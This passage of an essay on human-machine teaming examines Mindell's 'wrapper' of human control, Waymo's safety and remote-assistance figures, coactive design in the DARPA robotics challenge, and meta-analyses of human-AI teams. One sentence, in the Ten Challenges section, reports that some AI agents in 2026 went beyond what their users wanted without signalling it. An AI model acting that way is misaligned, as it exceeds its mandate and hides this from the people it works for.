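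These cases show that more computing power need not mean less human control, but not that human control made the missions safer, since nobody flew the same landings with and without it. Astronauts also belonged to an influential profession with a stake in flying. Mindell told his audience at Google that the Space Shuttle had an automatic landing system that its pilots never used, because they disliked the idea or had no way to test it. People may stay in control because the work goes better that way, or because they have the power to insist on it. The difference matters for any forecast about taxis, because most passengers don't want to drive.

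### Predator crews

Mindell says in Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017) that the US Air Force first envisioned the Predator, an armed surveillance aircraft, as fully autonomous. But in service, he reports in *War Robots Don’t Have Minds of Their Own*, a single combat air patrol, which uses four aircraft to watch a target around the clock, required more than 150 people. By 2009 the Predator occupied over 9 per cent of the Air Force's pilots.

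Predator pilots sit thousands of miles from the people they watch, sometimes keeping the drone circling one farmhouse for hours. One operator rejected critics' claim that this made killing feel like a video game. He told Mindell, "I'm taking real lives," and "I have to be really responsible for my actions." In the Google talk, Mindell said that Predator crews suffered post-traumatic stress disorder at about the same rate as pilots in the Air Force's crewed aircraft, though they faced no physical risk.

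Feeling responsible does not settle who is responsible. An operator who feels responsible for firing on the wrong house may have acted on bad information from others, and one who feels nothing may still be to blame. But the testimony counts against the idea that distance by itself makes a weapon's operator a bystander. Mindell argued that the word "drone" encourages that idea by attributing the harm to "technology" or "automation". He thought the ethical disputes over these aircraft "are about the nature, location, and timing of human decisions and actions".

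### The wrapper and the "perfect 5"

Mindell's most general claim from such cases, made in *Human, Remote, Autonomous*, is that every apparently autonomous system has a "wrapper of human control", without which the machine would be useless. The wrapper includes the people who plan the machine's work, maintain it, interpret what it brings back and intervene when something goes wrong. He proposed asking where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when, instead of asking whether a machine is autonomous.

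The question of when people act adds the most to the work of Bradshaw and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with people and machines working together at the same time. For Mindell, the wrapper extends into the past, because every operator deals with "designers and programmers who are still present" inside the machine, perhaps through code they wrote years before. The computers on flight 447 could have kept flying the aircraft after losing their airspeed data, but they stopped because programmers had decided that they should. Likewise, a spacecraft that lands "automatically" is in a sense controlled by the people who wrote its instructions months or years earlier.

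Values enter a machine in the same way. Mindell asked whether a driverless car should expect pedestrians to behave differently in different neighbourhoods. If engineers design it to do so, the car may give some people more room than others. If they don't, it may misjudge what people are about to do. Someone makes that choice, or lets the training data determine it, long before the car is on the road.

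Mindell conceded that "control" may need a new meaning if it is to cover decisions made so far in advance. A programmer has to guess at events that a pilot could respond to as they happen. He also accepted that software can do things nobody could have predicted, though only within limits that its creators set. Designers who set those limits help cause what the software does, but this doesn't show that they could have foreseen it, which blame usually also requires.

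Mindell called the best arrangement the "perfect 5", after the middle of the ten-level scale. The name is a little misleading, because at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 the computer selects an action and waits for approval. Mindell meant a machine whose operator understands it and can turn automatic functions on and off as circumstances change, as Armstrong did. His "5" therefore covers a range of levels, so the objection that no single level suits a whole mission largely doesn't apply. He considered it harder to build and more rewarding than full autonomy.

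### The forecast about cars

In 2015 Google was developing cars that would need no driver. In a review of Mindell's book for *Nature*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg recounted that Google's engineers had removed the steering wheel because they had concluded that the least reliable component was the human trying to take over. Mindell thought this was a mistake and predicted that the fully driverless model would not be the most successful.

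His technical reason was that Google's cars would have to identify every nearby object correctly, keep perfectly updated maps and avoid all software faults. He called this "a more brittle, less functional solution than a rich, human-centered automation". His social reason was that people would not be comfortable handing over something as basic as driving to "a big, opaque corporation". He was happy for cars to take over in traffic jams, but could hardly imagine a car without at least a red stop button. He argued that leaving out the button means assuming that other people understood the driving task completely in advance and that the person in the car has nothing to add.

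Bainbridge's work gives Google a better case than Mindell allowed. A driver who sits idle until something goes wrong is in the position she warned about, and a car that never hands over to its passenger avoids that problem. Mindell's solution was to keep the driver involved throughout. Both are reasonable responses to her warning, and the choice between them depends on how well each works on the road.

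### The robotaxi record

Google's project became Waymo, now owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Claire Yubin Oh of Sherwood News reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. In late 2026, InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* still put the number at over 500,000, in 15 American cities. In California, Waymo provided 1.53 million rides in September 2026, up by half from a year earlier, according to state figures analysed in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Tesla started later but is growing fast. It had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

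The most detailed safety figures come from Waymo itself. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and the company compares their crashes over that distance with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
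| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The top row amounts to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles on the same types of road, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The company also raises the human figure for injuries to allow for an estimated 32 per cent that go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo acknowledges that no comparison is perfect, and the benchmark excludes freeways. But its own crash data come from reports it must file with the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the work.

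Reporters have checked some of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports, from an analysis of the federal filings, that Waymo's crashes in the county tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but that its crash rate per million miles had fallen every year since 2023. About 80 per cent of the crashes in 2026 caused no apparent injury. Tesla's claim of zero injuries is harder to assess, because it comes from the company's website and Tesla did not answer KEDT's questions.

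Waymo's cars also fail in ways that few human drivers would. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists cars that drove past stopped school buses, entered flooded streets and shut down during a power cut. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because some had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. In early November three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone, and a fourth tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere and kept testing with specialists behind the wheel.

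When the autonomous cars met a difficult environment, people put human drivers back, as Mindell's main finding would lead us to expect. In terms of the 2013 figure, the state corrected over-trust by withdrawing permission for one kind of road. But Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May and resumed it at the end of July, so the human drivers may be there only until the software improves.

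### The people behind the cars

Nobody in a Waymo taxi drives it, but people elsewhere help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They do not watch the cars continuously. The driving software sends them a question when it needs guidance on how to proceed, and it can accept or reject their answer. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Only an American team that deals with crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla's staff have more direct control. The company told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*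 (2026).

All seven refused to tell the senator how often their staff step in. The California figures give a partial count for Waymo, whose cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. An average passenger trip was 4.25 miles, so if cars need help equally often with and without passengers, about one trip in fifty included such a stop. Staff may also help cars that keep moving, in which case they step in more often than this.

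A Predator patrol, by contrast, needed nearly 40 people per aircraft. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because Mindell counted everyone needed to run a patrol around the clock, while Waymo's 70 excludes mechanics, engineers and staff on other shifts. Still, the gap is so large that the two seem to be different kinds of human involvement.

At Waymo, the remote assistant also proposes and the computer decides, the reverse of level 5 on the old scale. The assistant's advice can still do harm. All the companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. We can't tell from one case how often this happens.

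### Failed forecast or surviving wrapper?

On a plain reading, Mindell's forecast has failed so far. The approach he expected to lose now leads the robotaxi business. The social part of his argument looks especially weak, since people pay for half a million rides a week from a subsidiary of one of the world's largest corporations. The technical part held up better, because a car that drives into floodwater is brittle in the sense he meant. But he wrongly assumed that brittleness would be decisive. A car can fail strangely in rare situations and still crash much less often than people do in ordinary ones.

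Mindell has two partial defences. He set no deadline, and most cars on the road still have a driver, often with some automated help. More importantly, Waymo's figures compare its cars with an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, whereas he recommended an attentive driver with very good automation. Such a pair might match or beat a robotaxi, but nobody has shown this on a similar scale, and it would require millions of ordinary people to stay attentive when they seldom have to intervene.

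The other reading is that Mindell was right because driverless cars still depend on human support. Their safety record reflects the whole operation, including remote assistants, people who keep the maps current, and crews who charge, repair and position the cars. Nobody outside the companies knows how the cars would perform without these people. Several companies design their cars to pull over when the connection to the assistants fails, so a fleet that lost all remote help would gradually stop at the roadside.

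We can accept all of this and still say that the forecast was wrong. In 2015 Mindell argued for keeping the steering wheel and a person in the car who could intervene. Counting a remote assistant in Arizona as proof that he was right replaces that prediction with a much weaker one, that a person would be involved somewhere.

The extreme environments Mindell studied were also a poor guide to taxis in some respects. Scientists send a submersible down because they want to see the seabed, so contact with people is part of its purpose, whereas a taxi passenger only wants to arrive. Each expedition is also different, while robotaxis make millions of similar trips, which gives engineers far more chances to find and correct a fault than they had in the missions Mindell studied.

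### What could count against the wrapper

The wrapper claim is hard to test because Mindell sometimes made it true by definition. He wrote that "only a rock is truly autonomous", then added that even a rock was formed and placed by its environment. If a machine has a wrapper whenever someone designed it or wants something from it, every machine has one. A taxi fleet that ran for fifty years with no staff would still have had designers and passengers. No evidence could refute the claim in this form, so the robotaxis cannot support it either.

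The claim becomes testable if it means that people must take part while the machine is working. A company could withdraw its remote staff for a day, on a closed course if necessary, and measure how far the fleet's service and safety declined. Regulators could track requests for help per mile as the cars enter new cities. In California the rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. If it fell to one per million miles, with no loss of safety and no extra staff elsewhere, a defender of the wrapper would have to admit that most journeys no longer needed it.

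Evidence can also test Mindell's historical finding that people add interventions as the stakes rise. Waymo's robotaxis already count partly against it, because they carry paying passengers through crowded cities without a driver. The freeway ban counts in its favour. Another useful sign will be whether the specialists now behind the wheel on freeways remain there once California is satisfied that the cars can handle a construction zone.

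## What must a machine do to work as part of a team, and do such teams do better?

A Waymo car that sends a question to a remote assistant works with a person for a few seconds. We can't tell how well the two work together just by counting the assistants. Some of the researchers who objected to the phrase "autonomous system" had already developed a fuller account of what working together involves, drawn from the study of conversation.

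### What people do when they work together

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) begins with two anaesthetists at a brain operation. The patient's heart had slowed, and the junior anaesthetist had overcorrected, so it was now beating too fast. His superior returned, looked at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic" (fast). The junior replied that this was "better than nice and bradycardic" (slow). From that reply the superior learned that the heart had been too slow before it was too fast, and the two could start looking for the cause.

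The chapter builds on Herbert Clark's 1996 book *Using Language*, which treats even a simple chat as a form of coordination. Clark used the term "joint activity" for an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other. Klein and colleagues say that the parties to a joint activity must intend to work together, and that what each does must depend on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are therefore not engaged in a joint activity, and neither are two researchers who each write half a paper and staple the halves together.

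The intention to work together takes the form of what they call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to take part and do the extra work of coordinating. Suppose Bob does not know the way home from a party and plans to follow Alice's car. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would alone and give up a complicated short cut, and Bob has to know that she has agreed to this. If a friend made the arrangement and Bob is not sure that Alice agreed, he may see her turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost and drive off, leaving her to circle back to look for him. The compact obliges each of them to tell the other before leaving the convoy.

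People who have made such an agreement must also be able to predict one another, at least roughly. A relay runner has to judge how fast a tiring teammate will arrive, and may start more slowly to take the baton early. Prediction depends on common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. It lets a runner shout "stick" instead of explaining that the baton is coming and the teammate should reach back for it. Some common ground exists before the activity starts, some comes from the parties' shared experience since then, and some comes from what they can observe of the current situation. It is never perfect, so they have to keep testing and repairing it.

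Lastly, each party must be able to redirect the others when conditions change, which Klein and colleagues call directability. Someone who performs a task in a way that their partners cannot influence is not coordinating with them, even if they are all in the same room.

Team members coordinate through signals, and a signal can fail at four points. The other person must attend to it, perceive its content, understand it and act on it. When a critical event appeared on a large shared display during an American army exercise, the brigade commander called one of his staff because the display gave him no way to tell whether that person had noticed the event. The call was an example of what these researchers term a coordination cost, the time and effort that people spend on working together rather than on the work itself.

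Klein and colleagues warn that the analogy with conversation has limits, since conversations seldom have a leader, a plan or a need for split-second timing. Clark's theory can also be hard to apply to real work. *Reconsidering Common Ground* reports difficulties in using it to analyse a recorded moment of abdominal surgery. It is best to treat the account as a list of things whose absence often causes problems, not as a proven method for building a good team.

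### Ten challenges for a machine

Engineers wanted to know how much of this a machine could do. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, turned the account into ten requirements. The requirements demand quite different things, though the paper lists them one after another.

A machine can meet some of these requirements largely by displaying its state and accepting commands. It must make its status and intentions obvious, be directable, and behave reasonably predictably. Flight management systems in airliners often fell short, leaving pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. A better display can help even if the computer has no information about who is looking at it.

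Other requirements seem to depend on some understanding of what the machine's partners are trying to do. The machine must model their intentions, interpret their signals, predict their actions, negotiate over goals when the situation changes, and help direct their attention to what matters. For example, an operator who pauses may be thinking, may have left the room or may have lost track of the plan, and a useful partner would respond differently in each case.

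The remaining three concern the working relationship. The machine must keep to a Basic Compact, its planning software must treat every plan as open to revision with others, and it must help to limit the effort that coordination takes. Part of the compact is simple enough for any machine, such as telling the others when it has failed or is about to. But the compact in *Ten Challenges* also requires the machine to understand and accept the joint goals.

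Displaying a state and understanding a partner are harder to separate than this grouping suggests. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without any visible sign until it nears the limit of what it can correct, and the crew must then take over a badly unbalanced aircraft. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but *Ten Challenges* points out that such an alarm will usually sound either too late or so early and so often that it becomes a nuisance. To choose the right moment, the machine would have to take into account what the crew already know and what else they are doing, which may require some model of the crew.

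The demands can also conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder for the operator to predict, and the operator may then stop adapting to the machine. For directability, the authors favoured policies, which are explicit limits on behaviour that people can change while the machine is running. A policy is dependable because it does not need the machine's cooperation, but for the same reason it is not an agreement. A robot that stays behind a software fence hasn't agreed to anything, unlike Alice, who agreed to the convoy and could have refused.

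The 2004 paper said that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into a human compact. It described future machines as teammates like small children or novices, literal-minded and blind to nuance. That description fits the language models of 2026 poorly, since one of them would probably have understood the two anaesthetists. But the compact requires more than understanding a partner. An AI agent that goes beyond what its user wanted, as some did in 2026, and gives no sign of doing so is like a driver who leaves the convoy without telling the others. Understanding the request perfectly would not make it a better partner. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can share an intention, but an engineer can ask the narrower question of whether it does what the compact would require.

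### Coactive design as a procedure

The requirement that a robot should "share common ground" is too general for a programmer to implement. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) tried to solve this problem with a procedure for working out which controls, displays and behaviours a particular team needs.

Johnson and colleagues start from capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources needed to do an activity competently alone. A party that lacks a needed capacity is dependent, and interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties manage such dependencies. Interdependence is hard when the work cannot proceed without the relationship, for example when a robot that can lift only 50 pounds has to move something heavier. It is soft when the help is optional but useful, such as one worker warning another that it has started to rain. They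 suspect that soft interdependence is what distinguishes great teams from good ones. A designer who only assigned each task to whoever could do it would leave no room for soft interdependence.

Each remedy can create a new dependency. A blind person may use a guide dog to get around, but then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

In this procedure, the designer first breaks the task into subtasks in the usual way and adds the capacities each one requires. The designer then lists the ways the team could do each subtask, naming one party as the performer and the others as possible supporters, and rates each party using four colours. The colours have different meanings for performers and supporters.

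| Colour | Rating as performer | Rating as supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Help could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Help is required |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

Next the designer reads across the rows. If the performer lacks a capacity that a supporter has, the team needs a relationship between them. If the performer is unreliable, or their capacities overlap, a relationship may be worth having. For each relationship they decide to support, the designer works out what each party must be able to observe about the other or the surroundings, what each must be able to predict, and how each must be able to direct the other. The answers are requirements that a programmer can build to and test. The aim is to provide only enough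 of each to support the chosen relationships, since too much information can overwhelm an operator.

Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis describes a simple case, a robot that could steer around obstacles but couldn't reliably judge whether it could drive over them. A person could judge this from a picture, so the robot had to ask before going ahead, show the person the obstacle, and act on the answer. Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed a photograph and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. Waymo cars request remote assistance in much the same way.

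The last stage is to check how each new feature affects the rest of the team, because a feature that helps with one subtask may remove help that another subtask depends on. This is how the method guards against the substitution myth.

### Picking up a hose

Johnson's team used the method in a competition that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran to encourage people to develop robots for disaster work. In its first phase, the Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas. The robot had to cross rough ground and drive a car. It also had to pick up a hose, attach it to a tap and turn a valve. DARPA delayed the signal between robot and operator by at least half a second and rewarded teams for sending less data, partly to push them towards autonomous solutions. Johnson's team accepted the penalty and gave the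 operator a large role.

The table below puts into words part of the team's analysis of picking up the hose, with the robot as performer and the operator as supporter.

| Capacity needed | Robot | Operator | What the design had to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take steps without falling | The only party that can do it | Cannot help, because the signal arrives too late | A very reliable walking program |
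| Recognise the hose | Cannot do it | Must do it | A view of what the robot's sensors detect, and a way to give the robot the hose's position |
| Place the hand for grasping | Can do it, but not reliably | Can make it more reliable | A preview of where the arm can reach, and a way to adjust the hand |
| Check the grip | Cannot do it | Must do it | A view from behind the hand, and a chance to stop before the next step |

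In the first row, the operator could contribute almost nothing, so the team worked hard on the walking program. In the second row, the team wrote no program for recognising hoses because the operator could do this easily. The team had only nine months to prepare and credited the analysis with saving much of that time. It also wrote that a program for recognising hoses "would never be as reliable as the human". Designers would now want to check that forecast before relying on it. The ratings describe one robot at one stage of development, and Johnson and colleagues accept that the table must change as the design does.

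To tell the robot where the hose was, the operator dragged a virtual hose onto the real one in a three-dimensional model of the scene. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid visibly away from the sensor data, and the operator dragged it back. The operator made 34 of these corrections over the five hose runs. To position the hand, the operator moved a virtual arm, which turned from green to red if the robot could not reach the position. Operators gave 99 per cent of arm commands this way. The team kept the old method of moving one joint at a time for the other 1 per cent, and without those commands it would have failed three of the five runs.

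The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it from start to finish. This often failed because, as the table shows, the robot could not check its own grip and the script no longer gave the operator a chance to check it. The team then let the operator step through the script and see each movement in advance. But the robot sometimes placed its hand badly, and the operator could only abort. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

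During the competition, the team ran 50 scripts in the hose task, and only half finished without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight. If the team had been unable to intervene partway through a script, any of these failures could have ended a run.

Twenty-six teams from eight countries had qualified. Johnson's team finished first with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of second place with 39 and third place with 34. The winning team's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's and less often than the robots of the other seven teams in the published ranking.

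This is a strong result for the team but limited evidence for the method. The ranking could also be due to the skill of the people who used the method, or to a walking program that kept the robot from falling. The method's inventors also applied it and reported on it, and they concede that a creative designer could have thought of the same features without it. The script's history is better evidence than the score, because the robot and the task stayed the same while the operator's role changed. But the team gave no success rates for the earlier versions, so we don't know how much each change contributed.

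Success in later rounds makes luck a less likely explanation. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team came first or second in each of the three phases, the last two with a physical robot. Only three of the 23 robots in the 2015 final completed all eight tasks within the hour, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*. The Robot Report attributes Team IHMC's second place to a "sliding scale of autonomy" that let the operator take over when the robot was stuck, and notes that the third-placed team, from Carnegie Mellon University, used a similar approach.

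Another team did well with a different priority. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon scored 14 of 16 points over two days. It was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or a physical rescue, and its members described a strategy of avoiding such failures. Designers have limited time, so working on recovery from falls leaves less time for preventing them. The interdependence table shows where help is possible, but not how to divide time between recovery and prevention.

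The ideas have since reached ordinary engineering practice. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote a guide for systems engineers whose ten themes include observability, predictability, directability and common ground, with interview questions for finding out what users need. Engineers' use of these terms is not evidence that their teams perform better, so we need experiments that compare human-machine teams with people alone and with machines alone.

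### Do people and machines do best together?

Many people assume that a person and a machine together will outperform either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. They called it synergy when the combination beat the better of the two working alone, and augmentation when it beat the person alone.

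To compare experiments that used different scores, they calculated Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. The combinations did clearly better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with AI at about the 74th percentile of people without it. But on average, the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23.

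The average combines results that differed widely by type of task. The combinations showed a loss in tasks where people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and a gain in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain over both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54. One set of experiments showed both effects with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

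| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would classify 88 per cent of the hotel reviews and 95 per cent of the birds correctly. A person who always knew which one to believe could reach those figures. People came fairly close with the birds, but with the reviews they did worse than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging when the AI is wrong.

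The comparison is harsher on teams than it may seem, for two reasons. The authors picked the better party in each experiment after seeing the results, whereas a manager often has to choose without knowing who is better. And when the two are nearly equal, the higher of their two noisy scores tends to be a little too high, which makes it harder for the team to beat. Neither reason could plausibly explain a loss as large as 0.54.

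A more serious limitation, which Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, is that the analysis covers only tasks that the person and the AI could each do alone. Picking up the hose would not have qualified, because the robot could not find the hose and the operator could not keep the robot upright. Only a team can do that kind of work, and the pooled figures do not show whether a team does it well.

### The evidence from generative AI

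Most of these experiments used older AI that classified or predicted things. Because creation tasks had looked promising, the authors recommended more research on generative AI, which produces text and images. Two years later they had enough of this research for a second analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of which the earlier study had not included.

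| Comparison (Hedges' *g*, with 95% confidence interval) | Mostly older AI, 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The pattern is the same, although language models can produce explanations, respond to instructions in plain words and do far more kinds of work. The loss in the bottom row shrinks to 0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments. The two columns do not establish a decline, since the intervals overlap and the tasks differ. There is still reason to expect the loss to grow. If combinations fall short mainly where the AI is better than the human at the task, better AI will put more tasks in that category unless people also find better ways of working with it.

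Only 54 of the roughly 450 experiments measured how the AI performed alone. The rest can show that people do better with AI, but not that the team outperforms the AI alone. Those 54 may also be unusual, since researchers are more likely to test an AI by itself on tasks it has some chance of completing. The gain in the top row may be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger effects.

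For the second analysis, AI agents searched for the papers, judged which ones qualified and extracted the numbers. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. This suggests that gross errors are rare, but two models may make the same mistake. The close match with the 2024 result, which people compiled by hand, is probably the better reason to trust the overall findings.

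The pipeline accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so it left out preprints such as Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a set of field experiments on AI agents in teams. Field experiments matter because most laboratory studies give strangers short, artificial tasks. *AutoAnalysis* found that people hired online for small tasks benefited less from AI than other participants did, which suggests that laboratory results may not carry over to people doing their own jobs.

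The best-known field experiment took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 of its professionals to work on real product development problems, alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it. A 2025 working paper had reported the same main result with 776 participants.

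This finding is striking for a manager because the AI made up for the missing colleague, at least on these problems. But none of the four groups consisted of AI alone, so the experiment measured augmentation, not synergy. Despite the title, we also learn less from it about teammates than about tools. A good reference library might also allow one person to match two without being a member of the team. To find out whether the AI worked as a teammate, we would need to know whether it noticed when its partner was confused, or changed course when the goal changed.

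### Were these teams?

A supporter of human-machine teaming can reasonably object that most of these experiments did not test teaming. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Woods criticised nearly the same arrangement in 1985, using the example of an imaginary computer consultant. The person cannot redirect the AI's reasoning, and the AI does not respond to the person's doubts. Hardly any of this meets Klein and colleagues' standards for joint activity.

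The objection is fair, but it is not evidence that better-designed teams would win. Researchers had already tried some obvious improvements. In the 2024 analysis, combinations did no better when the AI explained its answer or stated its confidence, although both make a machine more observable. In *AutoAnalysis*, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Language models may give more useful explanations than older systems did, or the experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways.

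The most encouraging results came from dividing the work. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to mean much. In the newer data, some division of labour was associated with better results relative to both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. The authors call this finding exploratory. They tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the labour may have differed from the others in other ways that improved their results.

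If the finding holds up, it only partly supports the teaming researchers. They had long argued that dividing tasks by ability is not enough, because much of the value comes from how the parties support one another. They give the example of two authors who each write half a paper and so are not working jointly. An experiment in which the AI drafts and the person checks the facts may have succeeded through specialisation alone, much as Fitts would have recommended in 1951, or because each could see and correct the other's part. The category is too broad to distinguish these explanations.

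An experiment could separate them by giving the same people and the same AI the same division of work, but letting only half of the groups see the AI's intermediate steps, predict its next move and redirect it midway. Researchers would also measure each party alone where possible. If the groups with these extra links did better, and also beat the AI alone, coactive design would have a kind of support that a robotics competition can't provide. If they did no better, the effort of coordinating would be a likely explanation, and the simple division of labour would be the better design.

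Legal, ethical or safety reasons may prevent an organisation from using AI alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, even if it would outperform a human-AI team. If a hospital must have a doctor make the final diagnosis, it needs to know how much better the doctor does with AI than without it, and on average that gain is substantial. But where the AI is the better diagnostician, the same experiments suggest that the doctor will sometimes replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The hospital then has to decide what purpose the doctor's final say serves and when the doctor should use it.

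## How is authority shared between people and machines, and what goes wrong when it changes hands?

A hospital can give its doctors the final say over a diagnosis, but that authority alone doesn't make them able to tell when the machine is wrong. Engineers on HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, used four terms to make these distinctions. Ability is having the skill and resources, including time, to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. Authority is permission to decide or act. Control is actually influencing what happens. Responsibility is having a duty beforehand and being answerable for the outcome afterwards.

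The engineers also distinguished permission to control something from permission to change who controls it. In normal driving, their car could steer once the driver had switched the system on. It could also suggest that the driver take over or let go, but it could not make either change by itself.

In their view, ability, authority, control and responsibility have to match. Nobody should have authority over more of a task than they are able to handle, or responsibility for more of it than they have the authority and ability to control. After an accident, whoever had more control should bear more of the responsibility. If the machine had more control, that responsibility falls on the people and organisations behind it. In an extreme mismatch, a machine would do the whole job while a person remained responsible for all of it.

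The project deliberately accepted one mismatch between the driver's authority and ability. When an emergency left the driver too little time to react, the car took control and braked, but the driver could still override it. The engineers allowed this because the law at the time required it.

These rules are for designing work and don't settle who is to blame after an accident. A drunk driver can't control the car but is still responsible for driving it. A manufacturer also can't escape responsibility by neglecting to find out whether its machine works.

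### Sharing control and trading it

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time, as when a driver steers through a bend while a lane-keeping system nudges the wheel. The HAVEit engineers compared this to riding a horse. The rider can guide the horse closely with a tight rein or leave more to it with a loose one, and the horse may shy from a danger before the rider notices it.

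In traded control, the person and the machine take turns. A pilot and an autopilot trade control whenever the pilot switches the autopilot on or off. Two airline pilots do the same when one announces that he is taking over and the other confirms it.

A transfer of control between a person and a machine can go wrong in two ways. Each may believe the other has control, so that neither is acting, or both may believe they have it and work against each other. The HAVEit engineers thought the first was worse in a car, because a car that nobody controls may crash, while a driver who feels the car resisting can usually take over.

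To prevent the first error, the car gave up control only after detecting signs that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal. If the driver ignored a series of increasingly urgent alarms, the car came to a safe stop and stayed there. This is a good safeguard, but a driver who has just woken up can grip the wheel without knowing what is on the road.

### When may a machine take over without asking?

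Aircraft designers long held that a human must have final authority over the automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argued in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that safety sometimes requires giving the automation final authority.

In one example, a driver is distracted while the car ahead brakes hard. The computer checks whether the traffic is dangerous and, if so, whether the driver is braking. If it detects danger and no braking, it can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. Automatic braking prevents the crash whenever both checks are correct. A warning also requires the driver to respond in time, so it can never prevent more crashes than automatic braking.

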